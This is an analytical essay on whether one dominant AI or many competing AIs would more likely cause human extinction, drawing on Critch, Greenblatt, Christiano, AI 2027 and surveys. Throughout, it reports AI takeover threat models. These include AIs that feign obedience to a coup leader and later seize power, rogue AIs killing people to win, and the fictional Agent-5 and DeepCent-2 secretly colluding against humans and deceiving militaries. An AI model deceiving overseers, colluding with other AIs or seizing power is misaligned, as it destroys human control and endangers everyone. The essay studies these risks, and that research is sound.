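If every AI served humanity as a whole, competition would do little harm. An AI that paused for a month would lose part of its share of resources to another AI, but neither would mind because both would use the resources for the same purpose. They could limit industry as easily as a single AI could, provided they agreed on what humanity wants. They might not agree, and one researcher who replied to Critch noted that serving many people takes extra work because somebody has to decide how to balance their wishes.

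The remaining danger is that an AI doesn't serve humanity as well as everyone believes. Critch warns against treating "almost perfect" as "perfect", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it willing to let everyone die. A single ruling AI then has a 1% chance of causing extinction. With five independent AIs, of which any four can stop the fifth, the chance falls to 0.1%. If one faulty AI is enough to kill everyone, the chance rises to 4.9%. If all five share the same faults, it stays at 1%.

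### The four cases compared

Mass death and extinction need separate columns in the table because, leaving aside the risk of war, the race mostly threatens people whom no AI is trying to protect.

| Whom the AIs serve | What decides the outcome with one dominant AI | What decides it with competing AIs | Deadlier for most people | More likely to end in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human | Whether it has even slight concern for people | Whether any AI will protect people despite the race | Competing AIs, unless concern for people is rare | One AI if concern is rare; roughly even if it is common |
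| Their owners | The wishes of one owner | Whether owners agree to limit industry, and whether they shelter people who own nothing | Competing AIs | One AI, though unlikely in both |
| A small group | The wishes of that group | Whether rival groups agree to limit industry | Competing AIs | One AI, though unlikely in both |
| Humanity at large | Whether the AI has a serious fault | Whether the others can stop a faulty AI | Little difference | One AI if the others can stop a faulty one; otherwise competing AIs |

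People may not know which row applies to them. Forethought warns that a coup leader could rely on AIs that only pretend to be obedient, and that these AIs might later seize power themselves. By then the leader would have replaced the soldiers and officials who might have helped to resist. A dictatorship that relies on one apparently obedient AI could therefore turn, without warning, into the rule of a single AI that serves nobody.

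## What risk do takeover and war add in each world?

Even if AI-run industry left farmland and the air alone, AIs might kill people on purpose to seize power, keep it or win a war. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt adds the risk from some of this killing to his 15% estimate for industrial expansion. All his figures assume that a takeover happens, and he defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of it.

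| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry doesn't cause extinction | about 25% of people on average, on the same condition |
| A wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people on average |

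If the three causes are independent, their combined risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 22%, close to his total. Without industrial expansion, the combined risk from the other two is about 9%.

Greenblatt writes about "the AI (or AIs)" and doesn't give separate figures for one AI and for several, so we can't tell from them which world is deadlier. The figures also leave out any war in which no AI takes over, such as one between governments whose AIs obey them, so they are a worse guide to the risk from competing AIs than to the risk from one dominant AI.

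### Why weaker AIs may kill more people

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a weak AI. It may threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. It may also have no reliable way to make people harmless except killing them. A very powerful AI can guard people using almost none of its resources, so it gains almost nothing from their deaths.

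Suppose an AI wants everything it can get, and killing people raises its chance of winning by *g*. Killing is then worth a share *g* of all resources to the AI, and it holds back only if the share *s* that it would give up for humans is larger:

*s* > *g*

If killing humans raises an AI's chance of winning from 90% to 95%, *g* is 5%, about 3 billion times what a ruling AI loses from a month's delay. Even an AI that would give up a thousandth of its resources for humans would kill them. But if the AI's chance of losing is already only one in a trillion, *g* can't be more than a trillionth, and slight concern for humans is enough for the AI to spare them. Greenblatt likewise thinks that tiny motives would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover, and that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger fraction of people.

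Killing people can also make an AI's takeover less likely to succeed. Greenblatt points out that an AI may need human allies for a while, and that mass killing early in the *AI 2027* scenario would only have provoked a stronger response. He adds that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. Commenters reply that coup leaders want a population to rule and fear sanctions, whereas an AI with enough robots wouldn't need subjects or trade. The comparison with coups therefore works best early on, while AIs still depend on human workers.

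One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubts that the number of AIs matters, as opposed to the power of the leading one. Greenblatt answers that many rogue AIs would be in many different situations, so one of them would be more likely to gain from something like a pandemic. Rivals can also force an AI to act while it is still weak. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over now, or a 90% chance if it waits a year. With no rivals, it would do better to wait. But if there is a 60% chance that another AI moves first, waiting gives it only a 36% chance (40% of 90%), so it would do better to act now, by whatever crude method it has.

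Another commenter fears that the crude method would be nuclear war. An AI could start one by hacking into military systems or faking a launch order, as long as enough robots and factories would survive for it to rebuild. The commenter adds that AIs obeying rival humans would face the same pressure to strike first.

Failed attempts can also kill many people, and several could happen in a world with many AIs. But it would take many such attempts to cause extinction. If each killed a quarter of the people then alive, five would leave 1.9 billion people, and it would take about 80 to kill everyone. The larger danger is that a single attempt causes extinction. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction over five attempts would be 23%. But a failed attempt is also a warning, and survivors might shut down the remaining AIs.

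Today's AIs probably couldn't take over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems can't make humanity lose control, though the article also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone?

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, expects superintelligence to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that humanity dies out or that a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, his estimates are not conditional on a takeover.

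One of his reasons is that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. He finds it unlikely that an AI would care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident. He also argues that armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise sharply.

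Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. The comparison is weak because passengers are all in the same crash, while humanity is spread over every continent. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, and the rest recovered. His point about resistance is better, but it applies mainly to an AI that people can still threaten. A ruling AI with a decisive advantage could ignore people or move them into shelters.

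He says that his figures imply that about 89% of people die on average if AIs take over. He doesn't show the calculation, but the number comes out if takeover happens in exactly the 29% and the 8%, and the 8% kills half of humanity on average:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) / 37 = 89%

On that reading, there is no takeover in which nearly everyone survives. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed no one, the average would fall to 70%. Much of his disagreement with Greenblatt could therefore be about how often an AI can take over without killing many people.

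Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh costs as carefully as these arguments assume. He says that when current AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and a superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even at great risk to itself. If it ruled alone, nobody could stop it, but competing AIs would have strong reason to try because it would endanger them too.

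### Why rival AIs might fight

War destroys resources, so two AIs that agree about their chances should both prefer a deal. Suppose they are equally strong and a war would destroy 20% of everything. Each has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80%, which is worth 40% to it, so both do better with an even split. But there are three ways for the deal to fail:

- Both are overconfident. If each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 52% from a war, and no division can give both of them that much.
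- One is falling behind. If its chance of winning will drop to 20% by next year, its rival will then expect 64% from a war and leave it at most 36%. It does better by fighting now for 40%, unless the rival can make a binding promise.
- Striking first helps. If whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, each expects 56% from attacking.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds all three problems in a race between the United States and China. AI capabilities are harder to assess than numbers of planes and missiles, and a secret cyberattack could cripple one side without its knowledge. Either side may fear that the other will suddenly pull ahead. An advanced AI might also find and destroy an enemy's submarines, or build a perfect missile defence, which would make a first strike tempting. The political scientist James Fearon doubts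 this, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that even unfounded fears could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

They acknowledge that AI could also help keep the peace by monitoring arms agreements, correcting misjudgements and helping countries make binding commitments. That would address the first two problems but help less with the third, because striking first would still be an advantage even if countries estimated that advantage accurately.

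People can die in such a war even if neither AI is hostile to them. Christiano worries that an AI may have to take resources from humans to win. Suppose two AIs each use 20 terawatts, as much as humanity does now, and double their power use every year. If one seizes humanity's 20 terawatts, it gains a year's lead. Once each AI uses 20,000 terawatts, seizing the same amount gains it only about half a day. The incentive is therefore greatest early on, while people still have a large share of what the AIs need.

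Conflict between AIs might not give people much chance to play one off against another. A commenter on Soares's post points out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered everyone else.

### War by false alarm

Critch describes a "flash war" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, one malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another, people make the final decision, but everyone still dies because those people have public orders to retaliate and a faulty system reports that an attack has begun.

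Better detectors would help, but Critch thinks the underlying cause is that the countries deter threats by making their own. With more rivals, there are more detectors that can fail. Suppose each country's detectors have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a false alarm that nobody catches. With two countries, the chance of at least one such alarm in 50 years is 9.5%. With ten, it is 39%. A single ruling AI may have faulty detectors too, but it would have no enemy to annihilate in response to a false alarm.

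A slower war leaves more time to make peace, but it could still be deadly. Critch imagines two sides that reluctantly build more and more robots to hunt each other's citizens until nobody is left.

Whether a war could kill everyone depends on the weapons. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of all people, with under a billion dying initially, and he sees no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues more generally that wiping out the species would be hard. But the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, warns that AI could lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, and could raise the stakes of a war by making the future look all-or-nothing. The fate of anyone who survived such a war would depend on the winner's goals.

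### Which killings need rivals?

Critch and Tsimerman group the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intends to kill them. They tell a story for each but don't estimate how likely any of them is.

| Who intends to kill | Their story | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland | Neither rivals nor a single ruler |
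| A state | Drones defend borders by fixed rules, and each violation sets off a larger response until the whole world is at war | Rival states |
| A company or other institution | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one releases deadly diseases with a vaccine only for its staff | Rival organisations |
| A few individuals | Terrorists and their AIs rehearse in simulated worlds, then attack everyone | Neither, but nobody must stop them |
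| AI | Two AIs win a war with the help of human supporters, build an economy that needs no people, and use the survivors as fuel and building material | A single ruler, or AIs that rule together, for the final killing |

The flash war belongs with the states. An AI that kills people to seize power belongs in the last row, but a single AI could do this without having rivals or already being in power. An AI that kills people because it dislikes them has the best chance of killing everyone if it rules alone.

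War between AIs is harder to classify. If the AIs destroy only each other's machines and people starve because the power is gone, the deaths are unintended and belong in the first row. For Critch and Tsimerman, using people as fuel is intentional, whereas Greenblatt counts taking apart living things for energy as part of industrial expansion. Adding a separate risk for the last row to Greenblatt's total would therefore count some of the same deaths twice.

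A single ruler would remove the danger of war between states or companies and could keep powerful AI away from terrorists, but someone would first have to gain that position. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state racing for a decisive advantage through superintelligence risks provoking a war with other great powers. The state could avoid that risk only if its adversaries didn't understand the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if they believed they could win the race themselves. Such a war would be caused by an attempt to gain sole control, but it would happen while there were still rivals. If it killed everyone, a comparison that began only after one AI was in charge would miss those deaths.

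## Would a world of many AIs stay that way?

Competition between AIs could end with one of them winning or with several merging. Any humans who survived the competition would then also face the risk from a single ruling AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that competition carries a 2% risk of extinction each year and lasts ten years. The AI that rules afterwards then causes extinction with a probability of 25%. Humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the competition and a 61% chance of surviving both stages, so the total risk is

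1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.75 ≈ 39%

If a similar AI had ruled from the start, the risk would have been 25%. Ten years of competition therefore raise the total risk unless they lead to a safer ruler. To offset the risk from those years, the risk under that ruler would have to fall from 25% to about 8%.

Competition that never ended could be worse still. If the risk of extinction stayed at 2% a year, the total risk would pass 39% after about 24 years, and humanity would have a 13% chance of surviving a century. A permanent world of many AIs is safe only if the yearly risk falls, which might happen once the AIs have most of their factories in space.

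### How competition could change the eventual ruler

A fight between AIs may favour those that don't care about people. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario with commentary, describes the advantages of unfriendly and friendly AIs. An unfriendly AI can cause harm wherever attack is easier than defence, and it can break the law without asking anyone's permission. In the story, one such AI helps criminal gangs so that governments will hire it to fight crime. A friendly AI has human support, at least if people can tell which AI is which, and the advantage of telling the truth when they investigate.

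A merger may favour humans instead. If one of the merging AIs wants people to live and the others lose almost nothing by agreeing, the joint successor may spare people.

The table compares these possibilities for two AIs. Each has an independent 75% chance of being friendly enough to spare humans if it rules. Both are friendly 56% of the time, exactly one is 38% of the time, and neither is 6% of the time.

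| How one AI comes to rule | Risk under the ruler | Total risk, with any years of competition |
|---|---|---|
| It rules from the start | 25% | 25% |
| The two merge, and one friendly AI is enough to protect humans | 6% | 23% |
| They fight on equal terms | 25% | 39% |
| They fight, and an unfriendly AI beats a friendly one two times out of three | 31% | 44% |

A merger could therefore just about make up for ten years of danger. But if the two AIs have identical values, merging doesn't produce a better ruler, and the total is 39% however the competition ends.

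### Can the leading AI pull away?

In their draft on the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI that prepares an attack while the AI behind it prepares a defence. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes three months to prepare and a defence takes one. A rival four months behind would have its defence ready after five months, which is too late. A rival one month behind would be ready after two, and both AIs would survive.

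Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than both defences and the lag. Either one would be enough for the leader to win. But a leader with many rivals has to defeat all of them. If it has an independent 80% chance against each of five, its chance of defeating them all is 33%. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. Both points are weaker if the rivals are alike, because one flaw in their software could expose all five to attack.

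The time an AI needs to become powerful cancels out of their formula because they assume it is the same for both AIs. Bostrom, whom they discuss, thinks the pattern of progress during that time matters. In his example, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. With a six-month lead, the first AI becomes strongly superintelligent three months before the second even reaches the self-improvement stage. The formula misses this advantage because it leaves out how strong the two AIs are when they fight.

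Whether a six-month lead grows depends on whether progress speeds up. If an AI's abilities double every year, the leader stays 1.4 times as capable as a rival six months behind. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is 2.8 times as capable after 21 months and nearly nine times as capable about two months later. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the leader is only 1.2 times as capable after three years.

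In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) expects something closer to the slowing case. He argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that hardware limits how fast an AI can grow, and that the gaps between competitors are narrow.

Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), examines the case for a single winner in more detail. Human organisations become less efficient as they grow, because staff pursue their own interests and messages pass through more layers of management. An AI whose parts all share one goal would avoid most of these problems, and none of its parts would sell its secrets. Wu accepts this, but answers that rivals can make the same discoveries independently because they build on the same science. Rivals also need only enough technology to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to develop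 than the means to dominate everyone.

Wu's main example is the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945 but still didn't gain control of the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that a breakthrough takes time to turn into power, although AIs might need much less than seven years. It is weaker evidence that a leader can't dominate, because the Americans may have been unwilling to try. Wu concedes Bostrom's point that what holds people back from seizing power would restrain an AI less.

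### How long do leads last?

Recent evidence is mostly informed impressions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagined a leading company whose rivals were three to nine months behind. At the start of 2026, AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for the lead, and its newer scenario puts two American rivals one month behind. In the example with a three-month attack and a one-month defence, this difference in lead decides whether one AI survives or several do. But neither figure is a measurement, and a company's private lead may be longer than its public products suggest.

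Companies may combine even if the leader is only slightly ahead. In the newer scenario, the two trailing American companies merge to catch up with the leader. The US government then finds that the leader's AI is probably untrustworthy and has most of the company's computing power sold to the merged firm. Three serious American competitors become one in less than a year, without any AI defeating another. A Chinese company that is six months behind remains competitive by twice stealing the leader's AI.

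### What if progress is slow?

A commenter on Critch's essay about the Production Web argues that slow AI progress makes both a world with many AIs and a world with one safer, but reduces the danger from a single AI much more. The commenter thinks that danger is minimal if progress is slow enough. This makes sense if people would have time to notice that an AI has bad goals before it became too strong to stop. Noticing a race helps less, because the competitors still have to agree to end it.

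Suppose that with fast progress, a single dominant AI contributes 40 percentage points of extinction risk and competing AIs contribute 20. With slow progress, a single dominant AI contributes 4 and competing AIs contribute 12. Total risk falls from 60% to 16%, but the share from competing AIs rises from a third to three quarters. That larger share wouldn't necessarily mean competing AIs are deadlier than a single dominant AI, because slow progress also gives rivals time to catch up, which makes a single dominant AI less likely.

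The commenter admits that the slow disasters would happen only if people kept missing chances to stop them. No historical case matches exactly, but the commenter thinks the response to Covid, the lead-up to the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis come close. The missile crisis is an odd example, since the two sides made a deal in time.

Industry could grow quickly even if AI research progresses slowly. If it took another thirty years to develop AIs that can run the whole economy, governments would have that long to prepare. But once those AIs existed, their industry could still double every year and make the Earth uninhabitable in twelve years. The extra time would help only if governments used it to agree on limits.

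### Rivals that merge before humans die

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, an American AI called Agent-5 secretly has goals of its own. So does DeepCent-2, a weaker Chinese AI, which recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their goals differ, but in 2028 they agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and the generals give the AIs more control. Both countries also set up special zones where the AIs run the factories, and by the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month.

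The two countries make peace in 2029 and, at their AIs' suggestion, replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve America, China and everyone else, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and it has no rival. By early 2030 its robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and its economy is growing too fast to avoid pollution. A few months later it kills people with engineered diseases. Buterin thinks better defences could blunt this attack. Robots scan the victims' brains for study or revival, so a reader who counts stored scans as survivors might not call this extinction.

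A single AI, Consensus-1, is in control when people die, so these deaths count toward the risk from one dominant AI. Rivalry helped it gain power, because fear of the other country made each army hand over control. But Consensus-1 isn't racing anyone when it kills people. In the scenario, starting to settle space a few years late would lose only a tiny fraction of what is within reach, and the AIs could take their materials from Mercury and the asteroids if they wanted to preserve the Earth. Humans die because neither of the AIs that designed Consensus-1 cared enough about them.

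The newer scenario from AI Futures Project also ends with a Consensus-1, but one of the AIs behind it is friendly. Two unfriendly AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained control of weapons in many countries. They offer to leave the Earth to Elara-3, a friendly American AI, if it shares the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, and the other two get a quarter each. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it accepts because a war would kill so many people. Humanity survives and settles Elara-3's quarter.

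Both stories are fiction, so they can't show how likely either ending is. The newer story's author is more optimistic than his colleagues about making AIs friendly, and he thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war. Still, they illustrate why it matters who takes part in a merger. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about the Earth, so one friendly AI with some bargaining power is enough to save it.

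The scenarios also suggest that rivals might build a joint successor instead of signing a treaty because each AI would keep its word only until it could win alone. In the newer scenario, the parties first enforce their deal by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. This is too expensive to continue for long, so they spend most of a year making chips that can run only Consensus-1, the joint successor.

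The author tried an ending without a joint successor and ran into problems, though he wonders whether he just lacked imagination. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model, but suggest that allowing it would tend to preserve several AIs. In both scenarios, however, bargaining leads to a single AI.

### Would an AI dare to build something stronger than itself?

A joint successor has to be powerful enough to control the AIs that build it. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a reason they might refuse to build it. He imagines an AI that only wants to make paperclips and starts out unable to take anything by force. He assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and use all resources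 to gain still more power, leaving none for paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. It would still use specialists in research, because they can't take its resources.

The paperclip AI could tell its specialist to hand over what it gains and then shut down. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be certain it had finished and so would keep running and gathering power.

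If Gans is right, worlds with many AIs could stay that way for longer, because AIs would be reluctant to merge or to pull ahead by building stronger ones. But his result requires an AI to be almost certain that it would lose control of the new AI. Suppose an AI can make 100 tonnes of paperclips by itself, or 10,000 with the help of a loyal specialist AI, but gets none if the specialist turns against it. If it maximizes its expected output, it will activate the specialist whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1%.

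Gans also accepts that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. Thompson cites Gans in his own model of when an AI would steal from people, but considers the harder case of an AI strong enough to control the AIs it delegates to. *AI 2027* makes a similar assumption, since its Agent-4 builds a later AI, Agent-5, that serves it faithfully.

Competition weakens the argument further. Gans's model has only one AI, which keeps its resources if it does nothing. If a rival is about to switch on a power-seeking AI that will take everything, holding back no longer protects those resources. The first AI would then do better to build its own specialist, even with only a small chance of controlling it.

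## Who thinks which world is deadlier, and why do they disagree?

Critch and Christiano worry more about competing AIs. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch says extinction is most likely to come from the side effects of AI systems that interact badly because they have different designers or owners. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

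Thompson takes the opposite view, because in his model people are better off with rival AIs than with a monopolist. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* more cautiously suggests that many AIs might be "the lesser evil".

Soares and Yudkowsky expect AIs that don't care about people to kill everyone, and their argument applies equally to one such AI or several. Greenblatt doesn't give separate estimates for the two worlds, but he thinks races and weak rogue AIs would add to the deaths.

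A comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives another reason to prefer several AIs. People might be too weak to defeat either of two superintelligent AIs, but strong enough to decide which of them wins. Both AIs would then have a reason to seek our support, though probably not for long. Once each AI has a hundred times humanity's industrial capacity, our support can decide the outcome only if their capacities are within about 1% of each other.

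### Bostrom and Hanson

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is best known for warning about a single AI that takes over the world, but it also has a chapter on worlds with many AIs. In that scenario, Bostrom expects wages to fall once machines can do human work more cheaply. People who own capital could become rich as the economy grows, while people who own nothing would depend on others.

Bostrom also applies Thomas Malthus's argument that a population grows until most of its members can barely survive. Digital minds could copy themselves far faster than people can raise children. If their number doubled every six months while the economy doubled every year, average income would halve every year. He worries that such competition could eventually produce a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious. He thinks a single ruler might still emerge. Most of the chapter is about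 whether life in such a world would be good, so it doesn't settle which world is more likely to kill everyone.

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy, which would keep any one project from getting far ahead. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a competitive economy of "ems", copies of human minds running on computers. Humans can no longer earn a living by working, but they start out owning much of the economy and can retire on the proceeds. People without property or anyone to support them would probably starve.

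Hanson therefore expects many competitors, and he expects humans to survive among them, at least for a while, because they own property. But he thinks the em economy might double about once a month. If energy use grew that fast from today's level, waste heat would cause a moist greenhouse in a year, and the retired humans would also need to own cooled shelters to survive.

### Hibbard's dilemma

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) calls the choice between one superintelligent AI and many "a real dilemma". He describes his political instincts as somewhat libertarian, which would favour letting each person or group have their own AI. But he thinks AIs with conflicting goals would compete and that it may be difficult to make all of them obey safety rules, so he proposes a design he calls collectivist and intrusive.

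He uses a formula to show what is at stake. An AI that serves all *N* people could score each outcome as

(1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*u*ᵢ)

where *u*ᵢ is how highly person *i* values the outcome and *f* gives extra weight to improvements for the least satisfied. A privately owned AI could instead use

Σ *c*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

where the weights *c*ᵢ add up to 1 and might match each person's share in the company. Somebody with no shares has a weight of zero, so their death doesn't change the score unless an owner minds. Having more AIs doesn't help such a person either, because forty private AIs would all give them a weight of zero.

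Hibbard fears that having many AIs could lead to "very bad outcomes for at least some humans", though he finds the results of competition very hard to predict. The AIs might cooperate to protect the people they serve, and even negotiate a shared goal. He also fears that whoever controls a single AI will abuse absolute power. Even people who prefer a single AI may not be able to get one, he adds. If rival companies and countries can't agree on a shared system, each may build its own, and those barely able to build one may neglect ethics in their hurry.

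Neither fear is specifically about extinction. Hibbard thinks the most likely future is one in which ordinary people can't compete but more intelligent minds look after them out of compassion, though he accepts that those minds might instead let ordinary people perish. He is optimistic that researchers will solve the technical problem of making AIs ethical, and considers the politics more dangerous. This puts him closer to those who worry about what owners will do with obedient AIs than to Soares and Yudkowsky.

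### How many small crises could add up

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks how a world of many powers could go badly wrong. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. He assumes that no single party dominates at first, that humans can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI pursues its goal without limit. The first assumption is easy to meet, since he thinks even the United States after the Cold War had enough rivals to check its power.

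In his account, some harms from AI make society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest. Constant attacks can exhaust governments, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong, and rich people who can buy protection have less reason to fix the problems.

As a hypothetical example, suppose terrorists release ten engineered diseases and a well-run society contains nine of them. If unrest and disinformation leave that society able to contain only five, then five diseases spread instead of one, even though the unrest itself may have killed hardly anyone.

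Bales then describes three ways this could end in catastrophe:

- Power becomes extremely concentrated, for example in a few totalitarian states or giant corporations.
- People hand over most decisions to AIs that compete on behalf of narrow groups, and can't take them back.
- AIs seize power from a society that is too weakened to stop them.

The first and third would leave fewer parties in power than at the start, so Bales gives another reason to doubt that a world of many powers would last. He also mentions a theory that the Spanish found it easier to conquer regions of the Americas where power was already concentrated, because one strike could capture so much of it. If the same is true of AIs, people would be safer with their own power spread out.

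He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and says he only wants to show that it is plausible enough to deserve more study. He also doesn't compare it with a world that starts with a single ruler. In his account, a takeover is the only one of the three routes that could lead to extinction, and even then people might survive in a world they wouldn't want.

### Critch's numbers

In 2024, Critch estimated that humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He divided the remaining 85% into two parts:

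| How humanity dies out | His estimate | When he mostly expects it |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first few AIs with human-level general abilities | 35% | Unavoidable by 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| People survive that stage but gradually hand over the economy, and then die from pollution, lack of resources, war or all three | a further 50% | The decisive changes come in the 2030s, and the last people die in the 2040s |

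He calls the second process "multipolar". Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving the first process, and the second can happen only if it does. In that case, the chance of extinction through gradual replacement is 50/65, or about 77%.

Critch's 35% and 77% estimates of extinction risk are for two ways people could lose control, not for a single AI and competing AIs. The first category, at 35%, includes cases where one of the first few powerful AIs escapes control while it still has rivals, or where several escape together. When a commenter asked how the categories fit together, Critch said that if people lose control of an AI and its industry then replaces them, he counts their extinction in the first category. Extinction as a side effect can therefore occur in both categories.

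The 35% also isn't conditional on anything. To turn it into the risk from a single AI, we would need to know how likely a single AI is. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that every extinction in the first category happens under a single dominant AI and every one in the second happens under competing AIs. Suppose also that one of these two worlds is certain to come about. If the chance of a single AI is *u*, the two risks are

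35% / *u* and 50% / (1 − *u*)

Neither risk can be above 100%, so *u* has to be between 35% and 50%.

| Chance of a single dominant AI | Extinction risk under a single AI | Extinction risk under competing AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 100% | 77% |
| 41% | 85% | 85% |
| 45% | 78% | 91% |
| 50% | 70% | 100% |

So the 77% figure is right for competing AIs only if a single AI is certain to kill everyone, which would make the single AI deadlier. A small change in *u* reverses the ranking. If 10 of the 35 points came from competing AIs instead, the two risks would be equal when *u* was 29%.

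The estimates are personal judgements. Critch bases the 50% largely on his belief that some people will accept being replaced by machines, and he doesn't show how he gets from that belief to the number. The commenter also doubted that gradual replacement would have time to kill anyone, because AIs capable of running the whole economy could develop weapons that kill much faster. Critch agreed that loss of control was the more likely cause of any extinction completed by 2035. The slower process he describes would take another decade or more, and humans would have to keep nominal control of very dangerous technology for much of that time.

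### What have surveys asked?

None of the surveys below estimates the chance of extinction separately for a world with one dominant AI and a world with many. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) comes closest. In August 2020, they asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say which scenario was responsible. Seventy-five replied.

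In one of the five scenarios, a single hostile AI quickly became capable of dominating the world. In another, several AIs learned during training to seek influence and later escaped human control. The other three were AIs that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want, war between humans, and deliberate misuse. The median answers for the five were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

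A scenario can account for a large share of catastrophes just because its kind of world is more likely, so similar medians don't mean that the respondents thought one AI and many AIs were equally deadly.

Respondents also disagreed more than the medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and nearly all respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Most weren't confident in their answers, and median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% had become less worried about the scenario with a single hostile AI since they started in the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these researchers may have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

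*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also asked about much more than extinction. One of its authors confirmed in a reply to readers that the question was meant to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. That catastrophe would come from having too little AI, and it has no bearing on how many AIs should rule.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked separately about mass death and disempowerment, but not about worlds with one AI and worlds with many. The median answer was 15% for both mass death and disempowerment, although only 12 people answered the question about mass death and between five and seven answered some of the others. One prompt asked people to consider whether a war between AIs would kill humans as collateral damage. A respondent who answered 15% mentioned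 such conflicts, and also the possibility that an AI would be too impatient to spare the Earth. The first requires several AIs and the second doesn't, so that 15% can't be assigned to either world.

In a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher seemed to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, that survey didn't separate extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts lists destructive competition as one possible route to catastrophe, but treats the survey result as general evidence rather than evidence for any particular route.

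Well-known individuals' estimates also don't distinguish one AI from several. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) repeats a list of them from Wikipedia that ranges from 0% for LeCun to more than 95% for Yudkowsky, with Christiano at 50%.

### The beliefs behind the disagreement

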